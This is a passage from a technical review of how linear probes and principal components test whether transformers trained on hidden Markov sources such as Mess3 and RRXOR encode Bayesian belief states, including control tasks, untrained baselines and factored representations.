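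*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* shuffles the labels only in the fitting data and keeps the correct labels in the test data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same design for judgements about social situations. If a probe fitted to shuffled labels still scored well on the test data, that would point to a fault in the fitting procedure or an imbalance in the labels.

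Beating shuffled labels is a weak test, however. A probe will pass it easily even if the activations record only the last token, because that token carries a lot of information about the hidden state.

### How far recent tokens go

Riechers and colleagues ran their probe on networks with random, untrained weights and got a poor fit for every source, including Mess3. They conclude that training creates the geometry. However, they report root mean squared errors, and an untrained network can have a large error and still have an R² well above zero.

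The reason lies in the source. Suppose a probe for Mess3 could read nothing but the last few tokens, with each token contributing separately to a sum. The rules of the source determine how well the best such probe would do. For three-token sequences, weighted by probability, the results are:

| What the probe can read | R² for the belief |
|---|---|
| the last token | 0.82 |
| the last two tokens | 0.94 |
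| all three tokens | 0.97 |
| the exact log-probabilities of the next token | 0.99 |

Longer histories hardly change the third figure. A linear probe fitted to the raw tokens, with no network involved, explains about 97 per cent of the variance in the belief states for Mess3.

An untrained transformer gives each token a random vector and adds it to the residual stream. The vectors for Mess3's three tokens are almost certain to be linearly independent, so a linear probe can tell which token came last. Attention with random weights also mixes in roughly an average of the earlier tokens. An untrained network should therefore score at least about 0.8 on Mess3, and possibly well over 0.9. This estimate is inferred from the arithmetic of the source and the architecture, not measured. A score of 0.82 would be consistent with the poor fits that Riechers and colleagues report, because it would leave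 a root mean squared error of about 0.3, compared with less than 0.02 for the trained network.

X measured this directly, using sources with four hidden states and six tokens. The sources all move between states in the same way but differ in how much a token reveals about the state. In the easy version, three of the four states each emit one particular token with a probability of at least 0.72. In the hard version, no state emits any token with a probability above 0.25. X compared the trained network with an untrained copy and with a probe that read only the last four tokens. The errors below are KL divergences, which measure how far an estimated distribution is from the correct one and are zero for a perfect match.

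| Version | R², trained | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The R² values look respectable, but training did not reliably improve them, and in every version the last four tokens predicted the beliefs better than the network's activations did. These results therefore give no reason to believe that the networks had learned to track beliefs.

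The hard version can't show that they had failed to, either. X stopped training once the loss came within 0.02 nats per token of the ideal observer's. In the hard version, even an observer who knew the hidden state would predict only about 0.019 nats per token better than one who ignored the context. A network that had learned only the overall token frequencies would therefore have met this criterion.

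The easy and medium versions are fairer tests, but X trained networks on only 1,200 sequences, each used at most 30 times, while Riechers and colleagues trained on about 512 million. The difference probably explains much of the disagreement over untrained networks, since light training gives a network little chance to improve on what its architecture already provides.

Training can also change a network's activations without changing its probe score. X grouped the activations into four clusters and compared the moves between clusters with the source's true transition matrix. In the medium version, the moves in trained networks matched the matrix more closely than those in untrained networks (a divergence of 0.221 against 0.271), even though the belief probe had shown no difference.

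The same problem arises outside HMMs. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to build candidate drug molecules. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy.

Riechers and colleagues also tried an alternative target. They replaced the source with an approximation whose states are the possible combinations of the last three tokens, and fitted the same activations to beliefs over those states. A network that stored each combination in its own direction would fit this target perfectly. Their network's activations fitted it much worse than they fitted the true beliefs. The errors for the two targets are not on the same scale, because the 27 combinations for Mess3 have a variance of about 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for the true beliefs. The result still rules out a simple store of three-token combinations.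 However, the activations could be a sum of contributions from separate tokens, which is the more serious alternative explanation for Mess3.

### Control tasks

Researchers who probed language models met these problems earlier. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes from the probing literature that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated control. The paper tests whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, and requires comparisons with both random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between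 the texts.

For beliefs, the surface classifier would be a probe of the token history. A random-label task that gave each different sequence its own random belief would repeat the shuffle, and the probe would fail. A closer match to Hewitt and Liang's design would assign a random point in the triangle to each combination of the last three tokens. As with the 36 beliefs of RRXOR, a probe that reads 64 numbers could fit all 27 combinations if their activations formed tight clusters. A high score would then show that the probe could fit almost any function of the recent tokens, including functions unrelated to beliefs.

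Recent studies have adapted control tasks to sequences, where a probe may succeed by reading only the position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two versions. One gives every activation at a given position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the average label at each position but removes the rest of the information.

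*Refit the Probe* (2026) instead swaps the labels of whole sequences, which also preserves how labels change from one token to the next. It applies this to three tasks with a definite hidden state, such as tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The control probes never did better than guessing from the position. The real probes were nearly perfect, except for one transformer's probe, which scored 0.94 on the hardest task.

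Position is less of a concern for the sources discussed here. If a source starts from its stationary distribution, the probability-weighted average belief at every position is that distribution, so a probe given only the position would have an R² of zero. If the source always starts in a known state, the average belief changes with position, and the experimenter should shuffle within positions.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* adds a caution about a control that seems similar but measures how well information survives compression. The control multiplies each activation by a random matrix that reduces it to 64 numbers, then fits the probe to the result. Those numbers still contain much of the original information, so a good score on this control does not count against the probe.

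### Whether the fractal is built in

The update rule alone produces the fractal, so even with all these controls, the picture shows only that the activations linearly encode the probabilities of three states. That claim is still worth testing because the network must compute those probabilities itself.

The fractal is even weaker evidence than this objection suggests, because a system that does not follow Bayes' rule can also produce a fractal. Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on several versions of Mess3 and plotted the principal components of the activations. They found a different fractal between the attention block and the MLP, and the belief geometry only after the MLP.

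They traced this earlier fractal to attention, which adds up one vector for each past token. Each vector points towards one corner of a triangle, and the weight of a token $n$ places back is proportional to $(1-3x)^n$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states. The correction each token adds doesn't depend on the other tokens. The MLP then stretches and compresses this pattern into something close to the true beliefs.

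Weighted sums of tokens easily produce fractals. For the version of Mess3 that Shai and colleagues used, the best linear probe of the raw tokens gives each token in a long history about half the weight of the one after it. Adding vectors that point to the three corners of a triangle, with the weight halved at each step back, is a standard way to draw the Sierpinski triangle, which is a fractal. A probe of the tokens alone would therefore produce a fractal with almost no computation, and would have an R² of 0.97.

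The evidence for belief tracking comes from the remaining 3 per cent, where the two patterns differ. After A, A, B, the exact belief is about (0.54, 0.42, 0.04), so state 1 is still the most probable. The best sum over three tokens gives (0.46, 0.55, −0.005), which puts state 2 first and gives state 3 a negative probability. To get such cases right, a network must make the effect of B depend on the tokens before it.

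The trained network evidently does this. On the same weighted measure, the best sum has an error of about 0.014, or 0.005 if averaged over the states, while Emneby and colleagues got 0.00009 from the network, which is at least fifty times smaller. For Mess3, it therefore makes more sense to report how much the network reduces the error left by the token history than to report R² alone.

### Longer training and larger networks

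If a network is learning the beliefs, the probe's fit should keep improving as the network's predictions do. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers, each with about 142,000 parameters, on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues did. Both the excess prediction loss and the probe error on held-out sequences fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in training cut them by a similar factor. The fractal became sharper throughout training.

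One further network trained for 100 million steps. Its probe error stopped falling at around 50 million, rose a little and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching a pattern near the exact beliefs that it could actually produce, since a transformer of finite size cannot compute them exactly. Let $g_n$ be the activations after $n$ steps, $g$ the pattern they approach, and $g + \delta$ a perfect encoding of the beliefs. If the squared distance from $g_n$ to $g$ falls as $An^{-E}$, the squared distance to the perfect encoding is

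$$An^{-E} - 2(g_n - g)\cdot\delta + \lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

At first the power law dominates. Eventually only $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ remains, which gives the plateau. In between, the activations may pass close to the perfect encoding as they move towards $g$, which gives the dip. Farrugia-Roberts worked this out after seeing the turn and correctly predicted the plateau before it appeared. However, a simple version of the model did not match the measured curve in detail, and a single long run is weak evidence for the model.

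If the explanation is right, a well-trained network should match an ideal observer's beliefs only approximately, so a small persistent error doesn't necessarily mean that training was too short. The experiment shows that probe error and prediction loss fall together, but it doesn't establish the direction of cause.

Farrugia-Roberts varied the length of training and left the number of parameters for later work. *Transformers learn factored representations* provides a little evidence on size. Shai and colleagues trained four-layer networks on sources built from five smaller ones, and residual streams of 120 and 480 numbers gave qualitatively similar results. However, a wider stream gives a probe more numbers to combine. With the same sequences, going from 120 to 480 quadruples the score that a probe fitted to shuffled beliefs would get on the fitting data, so experimenters who compare networks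 of different sizes need to rerun the controls at each size.

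## Choosing the layer

For Mess3, probes find the beliefs at the end of the last layer and at individual earlier layers. Shai and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on RRXOR, the source that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. For that network, the probe failed at every individual layer, including the last. Someone who tested only single layers would have reported that the beliefs were not linearly decodable.

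### RRXOR in the joined layers

Shai and colleagues found the beliefs when they joined the activations of all four layers end to end at each position, which gave the probe 256 numbers instead of 64. RRXOR has five hidden states, so its beliefs lie in a four-dimensional simplex. In a two-dimensional plot, the average activations for the 36 beliefs matched the predicted arrangement.

Joining the layers helps because a linear probe can then give each layer's update its own weights, which a probe of the last layer cannot do. The residual stream is a running sum, so the last layer includes everything that earlier layers added, but not as separate terms. Suppose layer 1 writes one piece of the belief and layer 2 writes another piece along an overlapping direction. After layer 2 the stream holds only the total, but a probe that reads both layers can subtract the layer 1 activations from the layer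 2 activations and recover each piece.

Each block receives only the residual stream at its own depth, so no component of the network receives the joined vector. The RRXOR result therefore supports the claim that the information is spread over the layers at each position, but not the stronger claim that the network uses a single belief vector.

Shai and colleagues then checked whether next-token predictions could explain the arrangement. For every pair of beliefs, they compared the distance between the transformer's representations of them with the distance between the true beliefs, and with the distance between the true next-token distributions. The R² was 0.95 for belief distances and 0.31 for next-token distances. For Mess3, both R² values were high because its next-token distributions are a scaled-down copy of its beliefs.

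The gap between 0.95 and 0.31 is weaker evidence than it looks, because any probe that fit well would produce much of it. The distances appear to be between positions after the probe's projection, and the probe was fitted to put activations at the correct beliefs. If the fit succeeds, the projected distances have to match the belief distances. The 0.31 is low mostly because of the data source. The 630 pairwise distances between the 36 exact beliefs, computed without the network, have an R² of about 0.24 with the next-token distances. A perfect probe would have produced 1 and 0.24, so 0.95 and 0.31 mainly show that the fit was good.

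### Is the fit good because the probe is bigger?

RRXOR can produce only 1,046 different sequences of one to ten tokens, while Mess3 can produce 88,572. By the formula for shuffled targets, a probe with 64 inputs would score about 0.06 on the RRXOR sequences by chance, and a probe with 256 would score about 0.24. Joining the layers is therefore guaranteed to raise the score somewhat.

Chance alone can't explain a close fit. If the joined probe had an R² of 0.95 over the 1,046 sequences, the standard correction for 256 inputs would lower it only to about 0.93. RRXOR is also a much harder test than Mess3, because the simple explanations that work for Mess3 fail here. Over sequences of one to ten tokens, weighted by probability, the best sum of contributions from the raw tokens explains about 15 per cent of the variance in RRXOR beliefs, compared with 97 per cent for Mess3. The exact next-token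 probabilities explain about 25 per cent, compared with all of it for Mess3.

It is harder to rule out that the activations for the 36 beliefs form tight clusters, which a probe could place anywhere. The probe's failure at single layers is some evidence against tight clusters there, since a single layer's 64 numbers would have been enough to place them. This doesn't rule out tight clusters in the joined space.

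Shai and colleagues report held-out and shuffled tests for Mess3 only. Four controls would address the doubts about RRXOR:

- Shuffle the beliefs and refit the joined probe with all its settings unchanged. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* does this in its own shuffling test, where the refitted probe keeps both the number of principal components and the ridge penalty of the main experiment.
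- Test on held-out sequences, but with a larger share for fitting. The Mess3 split of 20 per cent would leave about 209 RRXOR sequences to fit 257 adjustable numbers per state, so a least-squares probe could fit them exactly and learn nothing reliable.
- Hold out whole beliefs. Fit the probe on 30 of the 36 and see where it puts activations for the other six. A probe that had merely assigned positions to separate clusters would have no reason to place the missing ones correctly.
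- Reduce the joined activations to 64 principal components before fitting, so that the joined probe and the single-layer probes have the same number of inputs.

Probing the four joined layers of an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the fit comes from having four layers of arbitrary functions of the tokens. Measuring distances between the average activations before any projection would also help, because the fitting could not have affected them. However, a low match on these distances would be hard to interpret, since raw activations also vary with position and with anything else the network computes.

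### Where a network can afford to lose information

The next-token distribution for RRXOR depends on one number, the probability that the next token is an XOR equal to 0 minus the probability that it is an XOR equal to 1. The rest of the belief, such as the value of the first random bit, matters only for predicting later tokens.

In each layer of a transformer, attention reads the residual stream at earlier positions as it stood after the previous layer. In a four-layer network, later positions can therefore read what a position held after its embedding and after layers 1, 2 and 3. They can't read the output of layer 4, which goes only to the unembedding at its own position. So a distinction between hidden states that doesn't affect the next token has no further use after layer 4.

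Shai and colleagues therefore expect Mess3 beliefs to remain in the last layer, but say RRXOR beliefs may collapse before it. They cite a 2023 study by Pal and colleagues, who predicted distant tokens from a single activation in a pretrained language model and were most accurate when the activation came from a middle layer.

The theory allows this loss but doesn't require it. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it or writes over the same directions. In some networks, this early information is still present at the unembedding. The RRXOR network evidently did obscure the beliefs, but its probe scores don't show which blocks did so.

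The information must also have been useful earlier for the network to keep it. A later position could start again from the raw tokens, but it has only four layers to do so. After ten tokens, a network may have to check eight triples of neighbouring bits to find its place in the RRXOR cycle, which is easier if earlier positions have already done part of the checking.

### How next-token training rewards later use

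Training can teach a position to prepare for later ones because attention connects their losses. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit by imagining that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights. The gradient of the total loss is then a sum over pairs of positions,

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j,$$

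where $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$. The terms with $j = i$ improve a position's own prediction. The terms with $j > i$ change what position $i$ computes in order to improve a prediction made later.

Wu and colleagues use "pre-caching" for computing something now that only a later position needs, and "breadcrumbs" for computing something that helps now and also happens to help later. To tell the two apart, they train a "myopic" network with the $j > i$ terms removed and measure how much worse it does.

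In one synthetic task, breadcrumbs (features computed for the current output that also help with later ones) should not be enough. At each position the network reads a random number $x_n$ and a switch. When the switch is off, the correct answer is $x_n$. When it is on, the answer is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ doesn't help with the answer at that position, but if earlier positions don't compute their sines, a later position has to compute all ten at once.

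Two-layer transformers trained in the ordinary way computed the sum of sines in advance. After the first layer, probes at position $n$ recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, they recovered the earlier sines too, and the sum lay along a single direction. With the switch on one time in ten, the normalised loss was 0.016 for ordinary training and 0.97 for myopic training, against 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero. The ordinary network still computed the sines in advance when the switch was on only one time in a hundred, so about 90 per cent of them were never needed. Some quantities that the second layer no longer needed were still present at the end, an example of the leftovers described above.

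In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe circuit sharing, another way besides pre-caching that a transformer can learn features that don't help predict the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation that training rewards at one position also runs at positions where it is useless. They prove that, for any chosen layer and position, the gradient splits exactly into a direct part, a pre-caching part and a shared part.

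Rofin and colleagues found a pattern similar to the RRXOR result in the board game Othello. They trained a transformer on the moves of random games and fitted linear probes for the contents of each square. Some squares make no difference to which moves are legal next. Probes recovered these squares better than chance but less well than the squares that did matter, and the gap widened with depth. When the researchers traced the training signal, the direct part had no clear effect on how well the network learned the useless squares, while the pre-caching and shared parts both helped. Unlike in RRXOR, probes on single layers worked well enough, so information about the useless squares was only partly lost.

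How much pre-caching matters in language is less clear. Wu and colleagues found little of it in a model of GPT-2's size and more in one with 2.8 billion parameters. Rofin and colleagues trained much smaller models on simple children's stories and found that myopic training gave a much higher loss than ordinary training (3.29 against 2.53). Neither result settles the question for a network trained on an HMM, and nobody seems to have compared ordinary and myopic training there. If a myopic network trained on RRXOR predicted just as well and its joined layers still held the beliefs, pre-caching could not explain their presence.

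An experimenter who wants the whole belief in one place can also change the training objective. In a talk, Langford (2025) described the belief state transformer, which learns from pairs of a beginning and an ending from the same sequence. According to a theorem, the output of its forward encoder converges to all the information needed to predict the rest of the sequence. Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee this for any single layer.

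### Two fractals in one layer

Where you probe matters even within a layer. Piotrowski and colleagues found a fractal for Mess3 in the activations between attention and the MLP. Simplex explains that earlier experiments on Mess3 missed it because they covered only activations after an MLP.

The shape of this fractal follows from what attention is able to compute. At position $d$, an attention head adds

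$$\sum_{s \le d} A_{d,s}\, v_s$$

to the stream, where the attention weights $A_{d,s}$ are never negative and add up to 1. In a first layer, the vector $v_s$ depends only on the token at position $s$ and on the position itself. A full Bayesian update is different, because the effect of a token depends on the belief that the earlier tokens have produced.

Piotrowski and colleagues therefore ask what an observer would believe if every token had to contribute on its own. Such an observer starts from the stationary distribution $\pi$. For each past token, she works out what she would believe about the current state if she had seen that token and nothing else, and adds the difference from $\pi$:

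$$r = \pi + \sum_{n=0}^{d-1} \Big( \Pr(S_{\text{now}} \mid \text{token } n \text{ places back}) - \pi \Big).$$

For Mess3 the terms are simple. Let $b_z$ be the belief straight after a single token $z$. As the source moves on unobserved, a state with probability $p$ keeps it with probability $1-2x$ and gains from each of the others with probability $x$, so its new probability is

$$(1-2x)\,p + x(1-p) = x + (1-3x)\,p.$$

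This leaves 1/3 unchanged and multiplies any difference from 1/3 by $1-3x$. After $n$ moves, the token's correction has shrunk by $(1-3x)^n$, and the constrained belief is

$$r = \pi + \sum_{n=0}^{d-1} (1-3x)^n \,(b_{z_{d-n}} - \pi).$$

An attention head can produce this sum with one direction per token and weights that fall by the same factor at each step back.

### Three As

Take $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, one of the versions that Piotrowski and colleagues trained on. A single A gives state 1 a probability of 0.6, which is a correction of 0.267 to the starting value of 0.333. The factor $1-3x$ is 0.55. After three As, the constrained sum for state 1 is

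$$0.333 + 0.267 \times (1 + 0.55 + 0.3025) = 0.827.$$

Full Bayes gives a probability of 0.6 after the first A. The move lowers it to 0.15 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the second A raises it to 0.735. The next move lowers it to 0.554, and the third A raises it to 0.788.

| Tokens so far | Constrained sum for states 1, 2, 3 | Full Bayes for states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
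| A, A | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 |
| A, A, A | 0.827, 0.086, 0.086 | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 |
| A, A, B | 0.427, 0.486, 0.086 | 0.383, 0.463, 0.154 |
| a long run of As | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 |

The constrained sum is too confident because it counts every A in full, even though a second A from a source that tends to stay in the same state partly repeats the evidence from the first. It also gives state 3 the same probability, 0.086, after every three-token sequence without a C, so those sequences lie on a straight line in the triangle. Full Bayes gives state 3 more probability when the sequence contains both As and Bs. This bends the line, and the MLP has to produce that bend.

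Piotrowski and colleagues give two versions of the formula. The general one in their appendix produces the numbers above. The simplified one in the main text uses a matrix with each row rescaled to add up to 1, and gives 0.68 for the three As. For Mess3, the simplified version produces a pattern with the same shape but about 30 per cent smaller, so both versions give the same result when only shapes are compared.

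### How well the networks match

After attention, the measured pattern closely matched the constrained sum for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and the match gradually got worse outside that range. At high $\alpha$, this may be because the sum overshoots. With the settings that Shai and colleagues used in 2024, $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, it gives state 1 a "probability" of 1.29 after only two As. If the network followed the sum, its MLP would have to correct this large overshoot, so training probably finds smaller weights.

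The formula also predicts the decaying weights and the three directions that Piotrowski and colleagues found in the attention head. Attention weights must add up to 1, so the lengths of the vectors have to make up any difference from the formula. The second position attended unusually strongly to the first token, whose vector was correspondingly short. However, the embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign from the one predicted, and the researchers do not yet know why.

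Sources with $x$ above 1/3 are a harder test. Such a source is more likely to leave its state than if it chose evenly among the three states. Because $1-3x$ is then negative, the corrections should alternate in sign, which a single head can't produce because its attention weights are never negative. At $x = 0.5$, networks with one head predicted worse and had a distorted belief geometry. In networks with two heads, one head supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, and the final pattern closely matched the true beliefs.

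The MLP's role is less well understood, and no formula describes how it reshapes the pattern. In the published version, Piotrowski and colleagues extend the analysis to networks with several layers, where later layers refine what the first one built.

For RRXOR, the same formula gives a correction of zero for every token except the newest. The structure appears only in triples, so no single earlier token changes the odds of the current state. The network has to combine tokens nonlinearly before they become informative. This might help explain why RRXOR beliefs are spread over several layers while Mess3 beliefs fit into one, but it is a guess until someone traces the computation.

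### Using probes and principal components together

A probe fitted after attention would not have revealed most of this. If it were fitted only to the constrained sum, at $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the best linear map from that sum to the true beliefs would have an R² of about 0.98 over three-token sequences, weighted by probability. The experimenter would report that the layer contains the belief geometry, even though its main pattern is a different fractal built by a rule that ignores how tokens interact.

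Principal components show the difference, but they can miss beliefs that a probe finds easily. For $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the first component accounts for 96 per cent of the variance before the unembedding. Mess3 beliefs vary equally in both dimensions of the triangle, so that component is unlikely to be a belief direction unless the network has stretched the triangle a great deal. The beliefs may well lie in the next two components, which together account for about 3 per cent of the variance. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the first two components leave out more than a fifth of the variance, and Piotrowski and colleagues sometimes rotated the axes slightly to align them with the theory.

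It makes sense to run both methods after every attention block and every MLP, and to fit the probe to several targets at each point. For Mess3, the useful targets are the true beliefs and the constrained sums. If the probe fits the constrained sums better after attention and the true beliefs better after the MLP, the scores show where the update happens. A map from one target to the other already explains 98 per cent of the variance, so the comparison should use the remaining error. For RRXOR, the natural alternative target is the next-token distribution, and the probe should also be run separately on the joined layers, with their own shuffled control.

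When many places in the network are probed, the best score will be partly luck, so the experimenter should choose the layer on one set of sequences and report its score on another. The choice may also depend on sequence length. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, probe scores followed a different trend when sequences had only four tokens, because few different beliefs occur in such short sequences.

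## Sources with several hidden parts

Mess3 and RRXOR each have one hidden quantity, but many sources have several that change separately. For instance, a document's language can switch while its topic stays the same. A probe may recover the belief about every quantity from a network trained on such a source. This doesn't show how the network stores those beliefs, because very different arrangements of the activations allow the same result.

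### Joint and factored representations

Suppose three two-state sources run side by side without influencing each other. Together they have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint states. A belief over eight states is a list of eight probabilities that add up to 1, so it varies in 7 dimensions. An observer could instead keep one probability for each part, which takes only 3. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues call these the joint and the factored representation. For parts with $d_1, \dots, d_N$ states, they need

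$$\prod_n d_n - 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_n (d_n - 1)$$

dimensions respectively. For ten two-state parts, that makes 1,023 against 10.

The factored representation loses nothing if the parts stay independent once the observer has seen the tokens. The probability of each joint state is then a product of the parts' probabilities, so three numbers determine all eight. This holds if the matrix for each token is a tensor product of one matrix per part, which means that the probability of a joint move is the product of the parts' own probabilities. An update then turns one product into another:

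$$(\eta_1 \otimes \eta_2)\,(T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)}) = \eta_1 T_1^{(x)} \otimes \eta_2 T_2^{(x)}.$$

The parts may still influence each other through what they emit, because the observer sees that too.

A linear probe for each part works with either representation. In the joint representation, the probability that part 1 is in its first state is the sum of four of the eight joint probabilities, which a linear probe can compute.

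Probing for the joint belief is more informative. Suppose a source has two parts, and the observer's probability that each is in its first state is either 0.2 or 0.8, with all four combinations equally common. The probability that both parts are in their first state is then 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 or 0.64. The best weighted sum of the two separate probabilities misses each value by 0.09 and has an R² of 0.85. A linear probe must make this kind of error if the representation is purely factored, but not if it is joint.

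### Five parts in one stream of tokens

Shai and colleagues combined three Mess3 sources with two copies of Bloch Walk, a four-token source for which beliefs about the hidden state also vary in two dimensions. At each step, each source emits a sub-token, and each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations is a single token with its own number. The numbers don't show which tokens share a sub-token, so the network has to learn this from the sequences. The joint representation has 242 dimensions and the factored one has 10.

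The researchers trained four-layer transformers on eight-token sequences and counted the principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in the last layer. The count was about 100 before training, fell below ten early in training, then settled at 11. Exact joint beliefs have 242 dimensions, but about 135 components would explain 95 per cent of their variance because some dimensions account for very little of it. Linear probes recovered all five belief patterns, but only the component count rules out the joint representation.

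The main network's residual stream had only 120 numbers, too few for the joint representation, so the similar result with 480 numbers is stronger evidence of factoring. The representations were also factored for sequences of 33 and 101 tokens.

The factoring begins before the first layer. After training, the vectors that the network assigned to the 432 tokens varied appreciably in only about 12 directions. Identifying the sub-tokens separately requires 12 directions, two for each three-token part and three for each four-token part.

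### Varying one part at a time

A low total doesn't show that each part has directions of its own. To find those directions, Shai and colleagues varied one part at a time:

1. Fix the sub-tokens of four parts and run the network on many sequences in which only the fifth part varies.
2. Subtract the average activation over those sequences, which removes the contribution of the fixed parts.
3. Repeat with many other choices for the fixed parts, pool the results and find the principal components.

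In a factored representation, varying one part moves the activation in the same directions regardless of the other parts. In a joint representation, the directions depend on the other parts, because the probabilities multiply. With three two-state parts, varying one of them would move the activation in one dimension if the representation is factored and in four if it is joint. Adding these counts for all three parts gives 3 in the factored case, which equals the number of dimensions in the whole representation, and 12 in the joint case, where the whole representation has only 7.

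For the trained five-part network, the separate counts added up to 14 components, and the pooled data needed 12. Much of the excess over the predicted 10 came from the Bloch Walk parts, which needed as many as four components each instead of two. The small gap between 14 and 12 shows that the parts' subspaces share few directions. Shai and colleagues also read it as a sign that the subspaces are nearly orthogonal, but the gap doesn't establish that, because two lines that cross at 10 degrees span two dimensions just as perpendicular lines do.

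Their second measure tests for right angles. Let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be matrices whose columns are orthonormal bases for two subspaces. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of $Q_A^\top Q_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces, and

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{d_{\min}} \sum_i \sigma_i^2,$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The overlap is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 if the larger contains the smaller. Two lines at 60 degrees have an overlap of 0.25.

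A low overlap means little on its own, because two random planes in 120 dimensions overlap by only about 0.017 on average. The useful baseline is the same network before training, when the parts' subspaces overlapped substantially. Training reduced the overlap for all ten pairs of parts, but only in the first two components of each part, the number the theory assigns to it.

Varying one part at a time is straightforward only if the experimenter can hold the others fixed. Shai and colleagues also trained a network on a chain in which the sub-token from one part changed the rules for the next. It again took 10 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. For such sources, they propose taking each part's subspace from the weights of its probe, but they warn that an accurate probe does not imply orthogonal subspaces. If a network represents two beliefs along directions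 30 degrees apart, a linear probe can still recover both exactly.

### Noise that ties the parts together

The same researchers then changed the source so that factoring would make predictions less accurate. They replaced a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tokens with randomly chosen ones. The observer doesn't know which tokens were replaced, and a replacement gives misleading evidence about several parts at once.

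Suppose a source has two two-state parts, all four joint states are equally likely, and a true token reports both states. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, a token that reports the first state for both parts leads to these beliefs:

| Joint state | Exact belief | Product of the separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| first, first | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| first, second | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| second, first | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| second, second | 0.10 | 0.04 |

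The factored version gives too little probability to both reports being wrong, since it treats the two errors as independent.

Shai and colleagues trained networks at eight noise levels from 0 to 0.5. At every level, the activations shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. At noise levels up to 0.05, they stayed close to ten dimensions. With more noise, they gradually spread into more dimensions, but even at 0.5 the final distribution of variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

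The researchers conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring, even when it makes their predictions worse. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the model first learns whatever reduces the loss most. Learning separate beliefs about the parts probably reduces the loss much more than learning the correlations between the parts. Under either explanation, an experimenter who stops training early may find a factored representation of a source that doesn't factor.

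Recurrent networks show this tendency more weakly. An ordinary recurrent network with 32 numbers per layer needed 10 components for the five-part source, and one with 64 needed about 16. In LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep, the variance was already more spread out at 32 numbers per layer. An ordinary recurrent network with 256 numbers per layer was large enough to hold the joint representation, but its activations were still closer to the factored one. Linear maps recovered all five parts in every case.

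### Factored beliefs or factored predictions?

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs about each of the five parts match that part's next-sub-token distributions one to one, as they do for a single Mess3. The experiments therefore can't distinguish stored beliefs from stored predictions.

The output format alone could explain much of the result in the last layer. For independent parts, the probability of a token is the product of its sub-tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

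$$\log \Pr(x) = \sum_n \log \Pr(z_n),$$

where $z_n$ is the sub-token from part $n$. Because the unembedding is linear, the last layer needs to supply only the parts' separate log-probabilities, which vary in two dimensions for each Mess3 and three for each Bloch Walk, or 12 in all. That is close to the number observed. It does not account for the factored token vectors at the input. A combination of parts like RRXOR would be a better test of whether networks factor their beliefs.

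Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, studied how ten existing language models store two timers at once. They wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. One timer counts the sentences since the last switch of language, and the other counts the sentences since the last change of topic. Linear decoders recovered both timers from the middle layer of all ten models, with 84 to 96 per cent accuracy for the language timer and 40 to 53 per cent for the topic timer. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

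To test whether the timers depend on the same directions, Zhang and Marin-Llobet averaged the activations for each of a timer's three values and found the plane through the three averages. They then removed that plane's directions from the activations and trained a new decoder on the rest. The table shows how much of the accuracy above chance was lost.

| Decoded timer | Loss after removing its own plane | Loss after removing the other timer's plane |
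|---|---|---|
| Language | 84% | 1.6% |
| Topic | 57% | 2.8% |

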